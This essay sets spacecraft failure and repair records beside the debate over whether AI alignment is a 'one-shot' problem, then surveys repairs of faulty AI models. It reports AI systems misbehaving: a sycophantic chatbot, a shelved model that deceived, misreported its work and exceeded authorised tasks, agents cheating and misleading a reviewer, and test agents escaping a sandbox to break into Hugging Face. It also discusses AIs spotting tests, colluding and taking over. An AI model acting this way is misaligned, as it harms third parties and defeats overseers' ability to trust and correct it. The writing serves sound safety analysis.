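A spacecraft can be lost only once, so most of these must have been failures of individual parts that the missions survived. Ground tests found more than twice as many failures as occurred in space. About a third of the failures in space came within the first month.

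Insurers see a similar pattern today. ROOM magazine (2025) reports that a satellite typically has its problems in the first year and that its failure rate then drops. Engineers made most of the best-known repairs to Voyager 1 and Hubble after this riskiest period.

The figures for small satellites are much worse. Jacklin (2019), in *Small-Satellite Mission Failure Rates*, examined small satellites launched between 2000 and 2016 and found that 41.3 percent failed wholly or partly. Of all the satellites, 6.1 percent were lost because their rocket failed, 24.2 percent were total losses for other reasons, and 11 percent failed partly. Of the satellites that launched successfully, about 26 percent failed completely and about 12 percent failed partly.

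### Launch failures

Launch failures need a separate count because they provide no evidence about how well a spacecraft can recover. A single failed launch can also destroy many healthy spacecraft. The Vanguard USA's *ULA Blames Low Booster Performance for Vulcan Failure* (2026) reports that a Vulcan rocket carrying 40 of Amazon's communications satellites failed to reach orbit on 15 November 2026. Counting this as 40 spacecraft failures would badly distort the year's figures. Wall (2026), in *ULA traces Vulcan Centaur rocket failure to 'inadequate fuel supply'*, reported three days later that too little propellant had reached the first-stage engines, for reasons investigators had not yet found.

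A rocket failure can also delay a spacecraft that has nothing wrong with it. Blue Origin planned to send its Blue Moon cargo lander to the Moon in autumn 2026 on its New Glenn rocket, but a New Glenn exploded on the launch pad in the spring. *New Glenn Explosion Just Gave NASA a Headache* (Lapointe, 2026) reported that the rocket might not fly again for more than a year, so NASA began looking for another way to launch the lander.

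The rocket that carried Lunar Trailblazer worked properly, but Lunar Trailblazer and two other craft on board later ran into trouble. Universe Magazine's *Mistake costing $72 million* names the other two as Odin, a private asteroid probe that lost contact soon after launch, and Athena, a lander that tipped over on the Moon.

### Landings on Mars and the Moon

Landings are the clearest test of how spacecraft handle critical events, and there have been few enough to count them all. The table covers landers that reached Mars up to the end of 2026, except the two small Deep Space 2 probes.

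| Builder | Landers that reached Mars | Worked on the surface |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | 10 | 9 |
| Soviet Union | 3 | None, though Mars 3 transmitted for less than two minutes |
| European teams | 2 | None |
| China | 1 | 1 |

NASA's only loss in the table is Mars Polar Lander. NASA's record suggests that experience helps, but its first two landers, the Vikings, worked, and China succeeded on its first attempt in 2021.

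Moon landings are a better comparison because several new teams have attempted them recently. Twelve craft attempted a final descent between January 2019 and June 2025.

| | Landed upright | Landed but tipped over | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt by that team | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Later attempt | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The first-time crashes were Israel's Beresheet, India's Chandrayaan-2 and the first lander from the Japanese company ispace. The American company Firefly landed upright on its first attempt. Three of the four later successes were Chinese, and the fourth was India's Chandrayaan-3, which landed in 2023, four years after its predecessor crashed. But another ispace lander crashed in 2025, and Athena tipped over, as its builder's previous lander had.

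The table leaves out Russia's Luna 25 and the American lander Peregrine, which were both lost before beginning a final descent. Including them would make the record look worse.

With so few missions, the same record can support very different conclusions about reliability. If each of NASA's Mars landers had a 30 percent chance of failing, the agency would have about a 15 percent chance of losing at most one of ten. The landers also differed greatly, with some coming down on airbags and others on rocket engines, so their landings can't be treated as repeated trials of one design.

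### What the stories leave out

Famous rescues make spacecraft look more repairable than they are. A rescue takes weeks or months, so engineers can attempt one only if the craft survives long enough. MAVEN and Lunar Trailblazer ran out of power within hours, so there was little engineers could try. Failed rescues also tend to be forgotten, although NASA's attempt to lift the Swift observatory is still recent. In August, Aerospace America's *NASA calls off Swift observatory boost attempt, citing ‘control issue’* (2026) described it as a high-stakes plan to save a $500 million telescope. If the plan had worked, it would probably appear beside Hubble in histories of spacecraft repair.

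Published losses, by contrast, make faults seem fatal more often than they are. NASA convenes a board and writes a report when it loses a spacecraft, but few people outside a mission hear about a safe mode that ends two days later. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* describes about 30 cases, including the satellite Eu:CROPIS, which lost communication after a software update in 2019. The list is useful for learning what can go wrong, but it can't show how often software faults are fatal because it leaves out the ones that engineers fixed.

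Routine cases far outnumber the rescues described earlier. *A brief review of ground and flight failures of Chinese spacecraft* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2019) refers to data on 2,593 failures in orbit. Imken's 240 safe modes, together with the limit of 91 percent, suggest that a well-run interplanetary probe normally recovers once it has reached safe mode. They are weaker evidence about faults that prevent a craft from reaching safe mode.

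Combining these studies into a single rate would make little sense because Timmins counted failed parts on satellites from the early decades of spaceflight, Jacklin counted small missions, and Imken counted interruptions to expensive probes. Operators may also keep their findings private. NASA's board presented its conclusions about Lunar Trailblazer in August 2025, but the public learned of them only in February 2026, after NPR obtained the report through a freedom of information request. Moon Monday's *NASA falters in communications yet again with Lunar Trailblazer failure* criticised the agency for this.

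### Building the next spacecraft

The people who build a spacecraft survive its loss and can usually build another, so programmes can improve even when nobody can repair the craft that failed.

On 22 December 2025, the structure supporting a navigation satellite collapsed during the launch of Japan's H3 rocket. Mynavi News' *H3ロケット8号機の失敗はどうすれば防げたのか?* (2026) explains that layers of the structure had separated during manufacture, and that JAXA then found the same damage in every such structure it had already built. Technicians had followed the rules for making and inspecting the part, so the rules themselves were at fault. Engineers had assumed that testing a prototype of the rocket's nose cone, which used the same bonding method, covered the support structure too. After a strength test, they had checked only the structure's outside. JAXA now plans to examine the inside of such parts after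 testing and to bring in specialists from other industries that use the method.

Lunar Trailblazer's board shared its lessons with the team behind Escapade, a pair of low-cost Mars probes, before its report became public. NASA also gave the probes extra scrutiny before their launch in November 2025. Robert Lillis, who leads the mission, told NPR that he immediately thought of Trailblazer when no signal arrived on time. The probes were fine, but the ground antennas had been aimed slightly wrong, and controllers found the signal six hours after launch. Escapade will not reach Mars until September 2027, so this is at best an early sign that the lessons helped.

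Improvements can also reach later craft through their suppliers. Three motion-sensing units failed on NASA's two STEREO solar observatories between 2007 and 2014, and controllers lost one of the observatories shortly after the third failure. According to a review by NASA's Goddard centre, the manufacturer has since updated the design.

Fixing a known fault does not protect against a new one. Vulcan's strap-on boosters had nozzle problems on two flights, so its maker improved the nozzles. The improved nozzles appear to have worked in November 2026, but the main stage failed.

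Old mistakes also recur when the lesson does not reach the people who need it. Almost two decades before Lunar Trailblazer flew, *Lessons from Mistakes*, an article on the causes of past losses, advised reviewers to first ask whether a sign could be wrong. It gave the example of Skipper, a satellite whose solar panels were connected backwards. Engineers had checked the amount of current flowing between the panels and the battery, but not its direction. It also described TERRIERS, which was lost because its software did not account for one magnetic coil being installed in the opposite direction from the other two.

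Lockheed Martin had made Lunar Trailblazer's sign error before, when it defined the panel axes for Janus, a pair of asteroid probes that NASA cancelled and put into storage. Completing Janus first was supposed to reduce the risk for Lunar Trailblazer, and fully testing the Janus panels might have exposed the mistake. The board recommends correcting the definition if Janus ever leaves storage. NASA has selected copies of Lunar Trailblazer's two instruments to fly.

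## The dispute over whether AI alignment is like an unrepairable probe

NASA could pass the lessons of Lunar Trailblazer to the Escapade team because losing a probe does not harm the people who build the next one. Eliezer Yudkowsky regards *AI alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, as a *one-shot problem*. He argues that a bad enough failure with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would leave humanity no chance to try again.

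Yudkowsky made his fullest comparison between AI alignment and space probes in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which he published on the forum LessWrong on 4 May 2026. He and Nate Soares had already made the comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they also compared alignment to nuclear reactors and computer security. They argued in the book that the main difficulty is the gap between the time before an AI could kill everyone, when people can still correct their mistakes, and the time after.

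### Four premises

Yudkowsky argues mostly through historical examples, but his case rests on four premises:

1. A way to repair a system from a distance counters its inaccessibility without removing it.
2. Tests before launch never fully match the conditions of the flight.
3. A project can contain many recoverable errors and still be unrecoverable as a whole.
4. A bad enough failure of a superintelligence would kill the people who might have repaired it.

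If all four are true, humanity gets one try. Yudkowsky also thinks this try would fail with anything like present methods. That conclusion needs the further premise that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understands its probes.

His example for the first premise is Viking 1, whose last update misdirected the antenna it needed to receive later updates. He compares the ability to send updates to an aeroplane's wings, which keep the aeroplane up but don't remove its weight, so it will fall if they fail. In the same way, a probe with a command link is still out of reach, and if the link fails, engineers can't send updates to fix it.

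Yudkowsky doubts that a team would have even a 10 percent chance of landing a probe if it believed it could still reach the craft through software updates. In the discussion of the essay, Jackson Wagner, a former aerospace engineer, tried to check this figure. He guessed that such a team would have a 6 to 12 percent chance of getting a new upper rocket stage to work the first time and a 2 to 4 percent chance with the lander, for a combined chance of about 0.3 percent. Nobody has tested these estimates, but careful teams have struggled too. Only one of the six first attempts at a Moon landing counted earlier ended with the craft upright.

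For the second premise Yudkowsky uses Mars Observer. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the relevant physics, could test the craft in a vacuum chamber, and had spent years thinking about what might go wrong. But no test on Earth reproduced the eleven months of weightlessness in which the probable leak built up. (Yudkowsky puts the explosion at an engine restart, and the investigating board puts it earlier. His argument works with either.)

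The third premise comes from war. France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, in 1929, and Germany went around its strongest parts in 1940. An army can lose many skirmishes and learn from them, but a conquered country cannot go back and rebuild its forts. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy of composition to conclude that a whole project is recoverable because parts of it are. He assumes that engineers had also fixed other faults in Mars Observer before one destroyed it.

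Only the fourth premise is specific to AI. People can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill them, so they have to apply what they learn to systems that could kill them. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. The small loan is a poor test because a thief has little reason to steal ten dollars.

### What Yudkowsky grants

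Yudkowsky accepts that earlier missions and ground tests taught NASA a great deal, and thinks Mars Observer would have failed sooner without them. He denies ever saying that people must get alignment right from pure theory. He also accepts that some mistakes with a superintelligence would be survivable. Because humanity could launch another probe, he grants that the loss of Mars Observer was final only for the people who had staked part of their careers on it.

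Yudkowsky narrowed his claim further in a reply to a commenter who had taken "one-shot" to mean both that failure is final and that nobody can practise beforehand. He answered that war differs from policing because a lost war can end the country, not because warfare changes quickly. So a problem is one-shot because of what failure would do. The claim that practice will not prepare people well enough is a separate argument, and someone can reject it while still accepting that alignment is one-shot.

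Another commenter objected that every threat of extinction is final, so the label "one-shot" adds nothing. The most useful reply defined a try as critical if making it is likely to prevent further tries. An approaching asteroid may only set a deadline, because people could send a mission, watch it fail and send a better one. The Swift observatory's falling orbit also set a deadline. LINK's failure left the telescope unharmed, and another craft could have tried if Swift had stayed in orbit longer. A Mars landing, by contrast, is a critical try because a failed one usually destroys the lander.

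### How much weaker systems can teach

Much of the dispute goes back to an earlier list of arguments, Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He uses an example from machine learning to explain why a first critical try would be so hard. For decades most neural networks used sigmoids, complicated and fragile functions that pass signals poorly through many layers. Researchers later switched to max(x, 0), a much simpler function that works far better. Yudkowsky expects the first critical try at alignment to depend on the equivalent of sigmoids, because nobody will yet have found the simple methods that work.

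Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agrees in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano expects them to learn a lot, through much the same trial and error as in other kinds of engineering.

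In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith asks what it means to say that alignment must succeed on the first critical try, and whether that is true. He points out that a critical try need not be frightening. Sipping from a new bottle of water is one, since the water might be poisoned, but the chance is tiny. People also succeed at hard technical projects the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough. Carlsmith thinks the real worry is that AI will not allow this kind of practice. He treats that as a separate claim that needs its own defence, and notes that people could still learn from failures short of catastrophe, such as catching an AI trying to take over.

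Sam Marks, another researcher, wrote in 2022 that Yudkowsky's framing "downplays the importance of trial-and-error". He thought AI systems might start to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give researchers some chances to study the problem. In the 2026 discussion he restated his view in terms of probability, saying that each new level of AI capability brings some risk of an irreversible catastrophe and that work on weaker systems can substantially change that risk. How much it changes depends on the time available, the effort people put in, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

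Yudkowsky's defenders reply that nobody doubts people will learn something, and that he was asking whether they will learn enough. One of them gave the example of an artist who wonders whether this month's sales will cover the rent. Telling her that selling paintings brings in money doesn't help. Oliver Habryka, who collected the critics' statements for the discussion, thinks most of the critics are responding to a claim Yudkowsky does not make.

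That defence fits the 2026 essay better than *AGI Ruin*, the text the critics were responding to. One commenter reread *AGI Ruin* and found that it does say people can gather information from weaker systems, but is extremely negative about the value of that information. He judged Christiano's summary mildly exaggerated and Marks's accurate.

Both sides accept that a failure could be final and that experiments on weaker systems teach something. They disagree about how much of what people learn will carry over to stronger systems, and Yudkowsky does not measure this in his essay. He asserts that the step to superintelligence is much bigger than the step from NASA's test chambers to space, and calls the opposite view too foolish to state openly. His reason is that developers understand little of what happens inside their systems. That is a good reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't show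 how many there will be or how bad they will be.

Yudkowsky was more quantitative in an earlier online exchange. He imagined that two dozen conditions change between AI that people can safely study and AI that could kill them. In his scenario, researchers notice twelve of the changes from early signs, deliberately reproduce six more, and miss the last six. He concluded that everyone dies if a third of the researchers' solutions then fail under the changes they missed.

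One critic pointed out that the conclusion depends on how the solutions combine. For example, six safeguards might each have a two-thirds chance of working and fail independently.

| | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Every safeguard has to work | (2/3)^6 | 9 percent |
| One working safeguard is enough | 1 − (1/3)^6 | 99.9 percent |

Spacecraft designers deal with both situations. A landing needs a long series of steps to work, while a craft with a spare computer can keep operating after one computer fails. Designers also know that the assumption of independence can easily fail, as it did with Viking 1's backup transmissions.

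Gradual progress does not settle the dispute either, because small steps help only if the early ones provide evidence of what the later ones will do. A commenter who largely sides with Yudkowsky imagined physicists who fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb with a tenth of the yield, and then one with a fifth, would not make the full-sized bomb any safer.

Wagner pointed out that the essay does not discuss whether moderately capable AI systems could do much of the alignment research needed for stronger ones, as many researchers hope. He suggested several reasons why this might not work, including that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, and that alignment research may require an AI that people can already trust. This plan is central to many of the more hopeful views, so the essay does not address a large part of the disagreement.

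### How new and how critical

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about superintelligence, proposed considering "first" and "critical" separately in the phrase "first critical try". A try is *critical* if failure would already be unacceptable. It is a *first* try to the extent that it differs from earlier ones in ways that matter. In his example, a capsule carrying astronauts to the International Space Station is hardly a first try if ten identical capsules have already made the trip safely. The astronauts are different people, but that should not affect the flight.

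Missions described earlier fill all four combinations.

| | Much like earlier tries | Very different from earlier tries |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure probably recoverable** | Restarting Pathfinder's computer after another reset | Voyager 1's 2024 patch, which engineers could not test but could have replaced |
| **Failure final for the craft** | Opportunity's landing, three weeks after its twin Spirit's | Schiaparelli's landing |

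Kokotajlo puts superintelligence in the bottom right. He argues that an AI system will at some point be able to take over the company that built it, and will have to refrain. That situation will differ from every earlier test. The system may have a new design or new training. Its views may also change, because thousands of copies working together will encounter far more ideas and arguments than any test contained.

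He also expects more than one such moment, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. If a single critical try were the only problem, he would put the chance of success at about two in three. Two independent tries with a one-third risk each would fail with probability

1 − (2/3 × 2/3) = 5/9 ≈ 56 percent

At least one failure is now more likely than not, although each try is more likely to succeed than fail. Another commenter added that the risk has to fall quickly from one try to the next for the total risk to stay below certainty. The table gives the chance of at least one failure, still assuming independent tries.

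| Number of tries | Risk stays at 1/3 | Risk falls slowly (1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on) | Risk halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 50% | 44% |
| 5 | 87% | 71% | 52% |
| 10 | 98% | 83% | 53% |

In the third column, failure becomes certain in the long run even though each try is safer than the last. In the fourth, the chance of failure levels off at about 53 percent. Kokotajlo expects a limited number of tries, because some generation of AI should eventually find an alignment method that works for all its successors. Yudkowsky took a similar view in the discussion. He would count it as a victory if AI systems could stabilise the world and recognise that they did not yet know how to align the next generation.

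The one-third is a rough guess, and the independence of the tries is an assumption. If the same hidden flaw decided both of Kokotajlo's tries, a system that passed the first would also pass the second, and the total risk would stay at one third. But a success can also make people careless about the next try, which would raise the risk. Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of failure higher, at 80 or 90 percent, if companies race ahead with their current plans, because of secrecy, optimism and above all competition. His overall estimate of disaster is lower, since governments may agree on rules that slow the race.

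The split also shows two ways to reduce the danger. Realistic tests make a try less new, while monitoring and layers of protection make it less critical. Kokotajlo's team later published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the scenario includes a decade of alignment work and aims to keep the whole process reversible.

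Carlsmith describes in more detail how people might avoid critical tries altogether. He distinguishes four situations in which AI systems could take control from humanity.

| Who could take control | What would have to happen | Prospects for avoiding the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | That AI tries | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to stop any single system |
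| Several AIs working together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Several AIs acting separately within a short time | Many seek power at about the same time | Harder still, because blocking coordination does not help |
| Several AIs acting separately over a long time | Many seek power over a longer period | Easier than the short version, because people have time to correct each case |

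Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over. But using some AI systems to guard others moves the danger to the second row, because the guards might cooperate with the system they are guarding. Yudkowsky replies to plans of this kind that if the whole arrangement fails, everyone is dead, so the problem is still one-shot. He is right, but Carlsmith's arrangement could still make that failure much less likely.

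### Rockets do not know when they are being tested

In Kokotajlo's view, AI differs especially sharply from almost every other field of engineering because an AI may try to work out whether it is being tested. A rocket does not do this, so engineers can put a dummy with the mass of an astronaut in a capsule and expect the capsule to behave as it would with a person inside.

He imagines a capsule whose software contains a setting called "is_test", which engineers have to set to 1 in every test and to 0 only when astronauts are aboard. The setting affects many other calculations, and nobody can read the code. Even a perfect test record would be weak evidence about how the real flight would go. A sufficiently capable AI could create the same problem by itself, by recognising tests and behaving well until it had a real opportunity to misbehave.

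Some spacecraft have had an accidental version of this problem. Mars Global Surveyor worked normally for five months with damaged emergency settings, and Hitomi worked for 27 days with thruster settings that would destroy it. Routine operation didn't reveal either fault, because neither craft used those settings until something went wrong. But engineers could have checked by reading Mars Global Surveyor's memory or running Hitomi's settings through a simulator, and neither craft could have hidden the result.

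The closest equivalent in AI to reading a probe's memory is interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a trained system. Kokotajlo places much of his remaining hope in it, because catching a system that is going wrong would turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. Another commenter doubted this would be enough, because a company that found a problem might carry on for fear that a rival would catch up.

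A deceptive AI's first attempt to take over would be new to it as well, and some commenters asked why the same reasoning doesn't predict that the attempt would fail. Others replied that the stakes are unequal, because an AI whose first plan fails unnoticed can try another, while people who fail once may not get another chance. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 was also a single try, and it worked, so having only one try does not by itself make success unlikely. The odds depend on how hard the task is and who is opposing it.

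### A race between drift and correction

One commenter wanted to replace the word "one-shot" with an idea from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course. On this view, a system is lost when it drifts off course faster than its controllers can bring it back. Viking 1's controllers suddenly lost all ability to correct the spacecraft. Mars Observer's problem grew for months uncorrected because nobody could see it. In 1940, France expected the Germans to advance more slowly, and its own army to respond faster, than they did.

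The time inequality set out at the start leads to much the same view, since faster drift leaves less time before the damage is permanent. Voyager 1 was much farther away than MAVEN, but engineers could repair it because its fault was not getting worse, whereas MAVEN ran out of power within hours.

The control-theory reading also replaces the dispute over a label with questions that people could try to answer: how fast an AI system could go wrong, how soon anyone would notice, how long a correction would take, and whether the means of correction would still work. The same commenter thinks AI makes all of these problems worse, because a system could act faster than people, hide what it was doing and interfere with attempts to correct it. Ordinary control theory has no ready method for dealing with an opponent that plans, although game theory studies such cases.

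How quickly a fault is corrected depends on managers as well as engineers. Kokotajlo reports that in several war games at the AI Futures Project, the AI systems told company heads that they needed more time because they could not reliably align the next generation. The company heads overruled them because they feared their rivals. A war game is weak evidence about what real executives would do, but tight schedules have also hurt space missions, including Spirit's.

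### The premises and the space record

| Premise | Cases that support it | Cases that limit it |
|---|---|---|
| A repair route counters inaccessibility without removing it | Viking 1, Mars Global Surveyor, Lunar Trailblazer | Spirit, SOHO and Voyager 2, which each had another way back |
| Tests differ from flight | Mars Observer, Schiaparelli's parachute | Hubble, Mars Polar Lander and Lunar Trailblazer, whose faults a feasible test could have revealed |
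| Recoverable errors do not make the whole recoverable | Lunar Trailblazer | Galileo, which lost its main antenna and still met most of its goals |
| A bad enough failure removes the repairers | None | Every loss, since the builders survived |

The record clearly supports the premise about repair routes, most plainly with Viking 1. But such routes seem to fail rarely on well-run probes. At least 91 percent of the 240 safe modes in Imken's list did not end a mission. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's own comparison to airliners, which all have weight though very few fall. Engineers can also reduce the danger by adding repair routes that do not share a weakness, such as the hardware command that saved Spirit.

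Evidence for the premise about testing is more mixed when missions other than Mars Observer are considered. Good tests existed for Hubble and Mars Polar Lander, but people ignored the result or did not repeat the test properly. This is still a concern, since AI developers could also skip tests, but it does not show that testing cannot work. The James Webb Space Telescope was tested much more fully than Hubble and has worked without any plan for servicing.

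Ground tests caught about 70 percent of all the failures (12 of every 17) on the 39 satellites from the 1960s and 1970s that Timmins compared. This figure is rough and isn't direct evidence about AI, but the AI debate lacks a measurement of this kind. Researchers could try to collect one by recording which problems they find before releasing an AI system and which appear only afterwards.

The premise about recoverable errors is partly a matter of logic, and both the earlier calculation about repeated faults and the loss of Lunar Trailblazer support it. But "the whole" can also fail only in part, as it did on Galileo, and MAVEN had met its goals long before NASA lost it. Yudkowsky's argument requires a failure that leaves nothing worth having, and most mission losses are less complete than that.

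No spacecraft failure tests the premise that failure would remove the people who could make repairs. Viking 1 comes closest, but its engineers were still alive to work out what had happened. Space programmes improve after a loss only because people are left to try again, so their record shows how much humanity would lose if the premise were true of superintelligence. Whether it is true depends on the system's goals and capabilities.

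## How faults in AI systems have been found and repaired

No known AI failure has removed the people who could correct it, so developers have been able to practise repairs. How easily they can repair a model depends partly on who holds its *weights*, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. The developer of a *hosted model* keeps the weights on computers it controls, and people use the model over the internet. Some developers publish their weights instead, so anyone can download and run the model.

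### Withdrawing a flattering chatbot

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, began releasing a new version of its model GPT-4o. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with people too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the repair. Engineers finished the rollout on Friday, monitored the model's use over the weekend, and could see the fault by Sunday. That night they limited the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

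Like many spacecraft recoveries, this one had two stages, and the earlier GPT-4o played the part of a spacecraft's old software image.

OpenAI did this without a full diagnosis. Its early assessment was that several changes, each useful by itself, had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

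A single rollback corrected the model for all of ChatGPT's users, who numbered 500 million a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback could not undo the conversations they had already had. OpenAI acknowledged that sycophantic behaviour raises mental health concerns, so some harm may have continued after the model was corrected.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but its automated test results looked good and a small group of trial users liked it. OpenAI launched the model, and later called this the wrong decision. None of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Perkin-Elmer also discounted warnings about Hubble's mirror, though those warnings were readings and much clearer than the testers' unease. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat behavioural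 faults as a reason to block a launch.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, tests caught a fault in an AI model before its release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests misreported what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

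Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was now less likely to slack off when a task became hard. This improvement was part of the difficulty, because a model that persists with hard tasks is more useful but may also persist after it should have stopped.

The decision shows that OpenAI noticed the fault and was willing to lose a release over it, but it is not yet evidence of a repair. Zvi's *AI #195* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among November's new models, though a higher version number does not show that engineers removed the faults they had found in 6.1.

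### Retraining a faulty model

A rollback works only if an earlier version lacked the fault. Otherwise engineers have to change the model itself, usually by training it further. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI systems could do this work. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and inventing claims that a source does not support, and for each failure they picked a small model with published weights.

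Five AI agents, all running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time. Each agent followed the same cycle:

1. It read a survey of earlier research and the results the other agents had posted.
2. It chose a training method and described it in a short paper.
3. A separate AI monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor.
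5. A separate program scored the result, and the agent began again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each test was the share of the remaining gap that the training closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

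For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on another test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the researchers let agents optimise for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

The system mitigates the problem, as the paper's title says, but does not eliminate it. In the researchers' comparison runs on sycophancy, for example, the complete system closed 23 to 29 percent of the gap.

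Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea in every case, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefits from luck.

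The researchers found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of these attempts produced a method that the paper reports as a success, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

A last experiment came closer to how a developer might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before that version had gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score in an automated behaviour audit to 65 percent. The released version, which had the full training, scored 72 percent. Both figures cover only the ten chosen failures, and the researchers did not check whether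 the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

By design, the study included only failures that already had a test, which left out the hardest part of the problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when people cannot easily judge the quality of research, automated researchers could produce a convincing safety case with a serious error that both people and AI systems could miss.

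### Slow detection at OpenAI

Developers cannot write a test for a failure they have not recognised. An AI system connected to real computers can also do damage while engineers are still testing it, whereas a probe cannot endanger Mars before launch. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

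The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage, and OpenAI closes the routes it knows about |
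| 7 July | Tests of hacking skills resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 23 July | OpenAI has locked down the weights of this family of models |
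| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version still running and shuts it down |

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it but did not know whose it was. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to recognise its part in it. The company had seen signs of trouble about eight weeks earlier, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as warnings that it missed or failed to act on.

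The telemetry was adequate, at least at first, but people did not connect the separate observations. The leaders who handled the alert of 5 July did not grasp the importance of what another team had seen in May, much as Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators did not know that the spacecraft was already sending the figures they needed. OpenAI's response on 5 July closed particular routes out of the test environment but did not change the models' behaviour, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

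OpenAI had also reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It later ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on a sample of the July records and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour together with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 700 agents in the attack. OpenAI and METR both connect the attack with test questions that had no legitimate solution. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for answers to copy, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The motive affects the remedy, since hiding the answers better would do little about an agent that is trying to fool the scoring system.

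The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not check OpenAI's own report or its planned fixes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what a fuller inquiry would need, including interviews with staff and the ability to run the same models in similar situations. The boards that investigated lost Mars probes could never rerun the mission, but an AI developer that gives investigators access can come close to rerunning an incident as often as it likes.

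OpenAI took longer to discover another incident, in which one of its experimental models accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This happened in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. It was public by 29 September, when Rai mentioned it. OpenAI had been reviewing its models' past activity since July. In September it reported six further incidents and said it would publish such reports regularly (Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026)). By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

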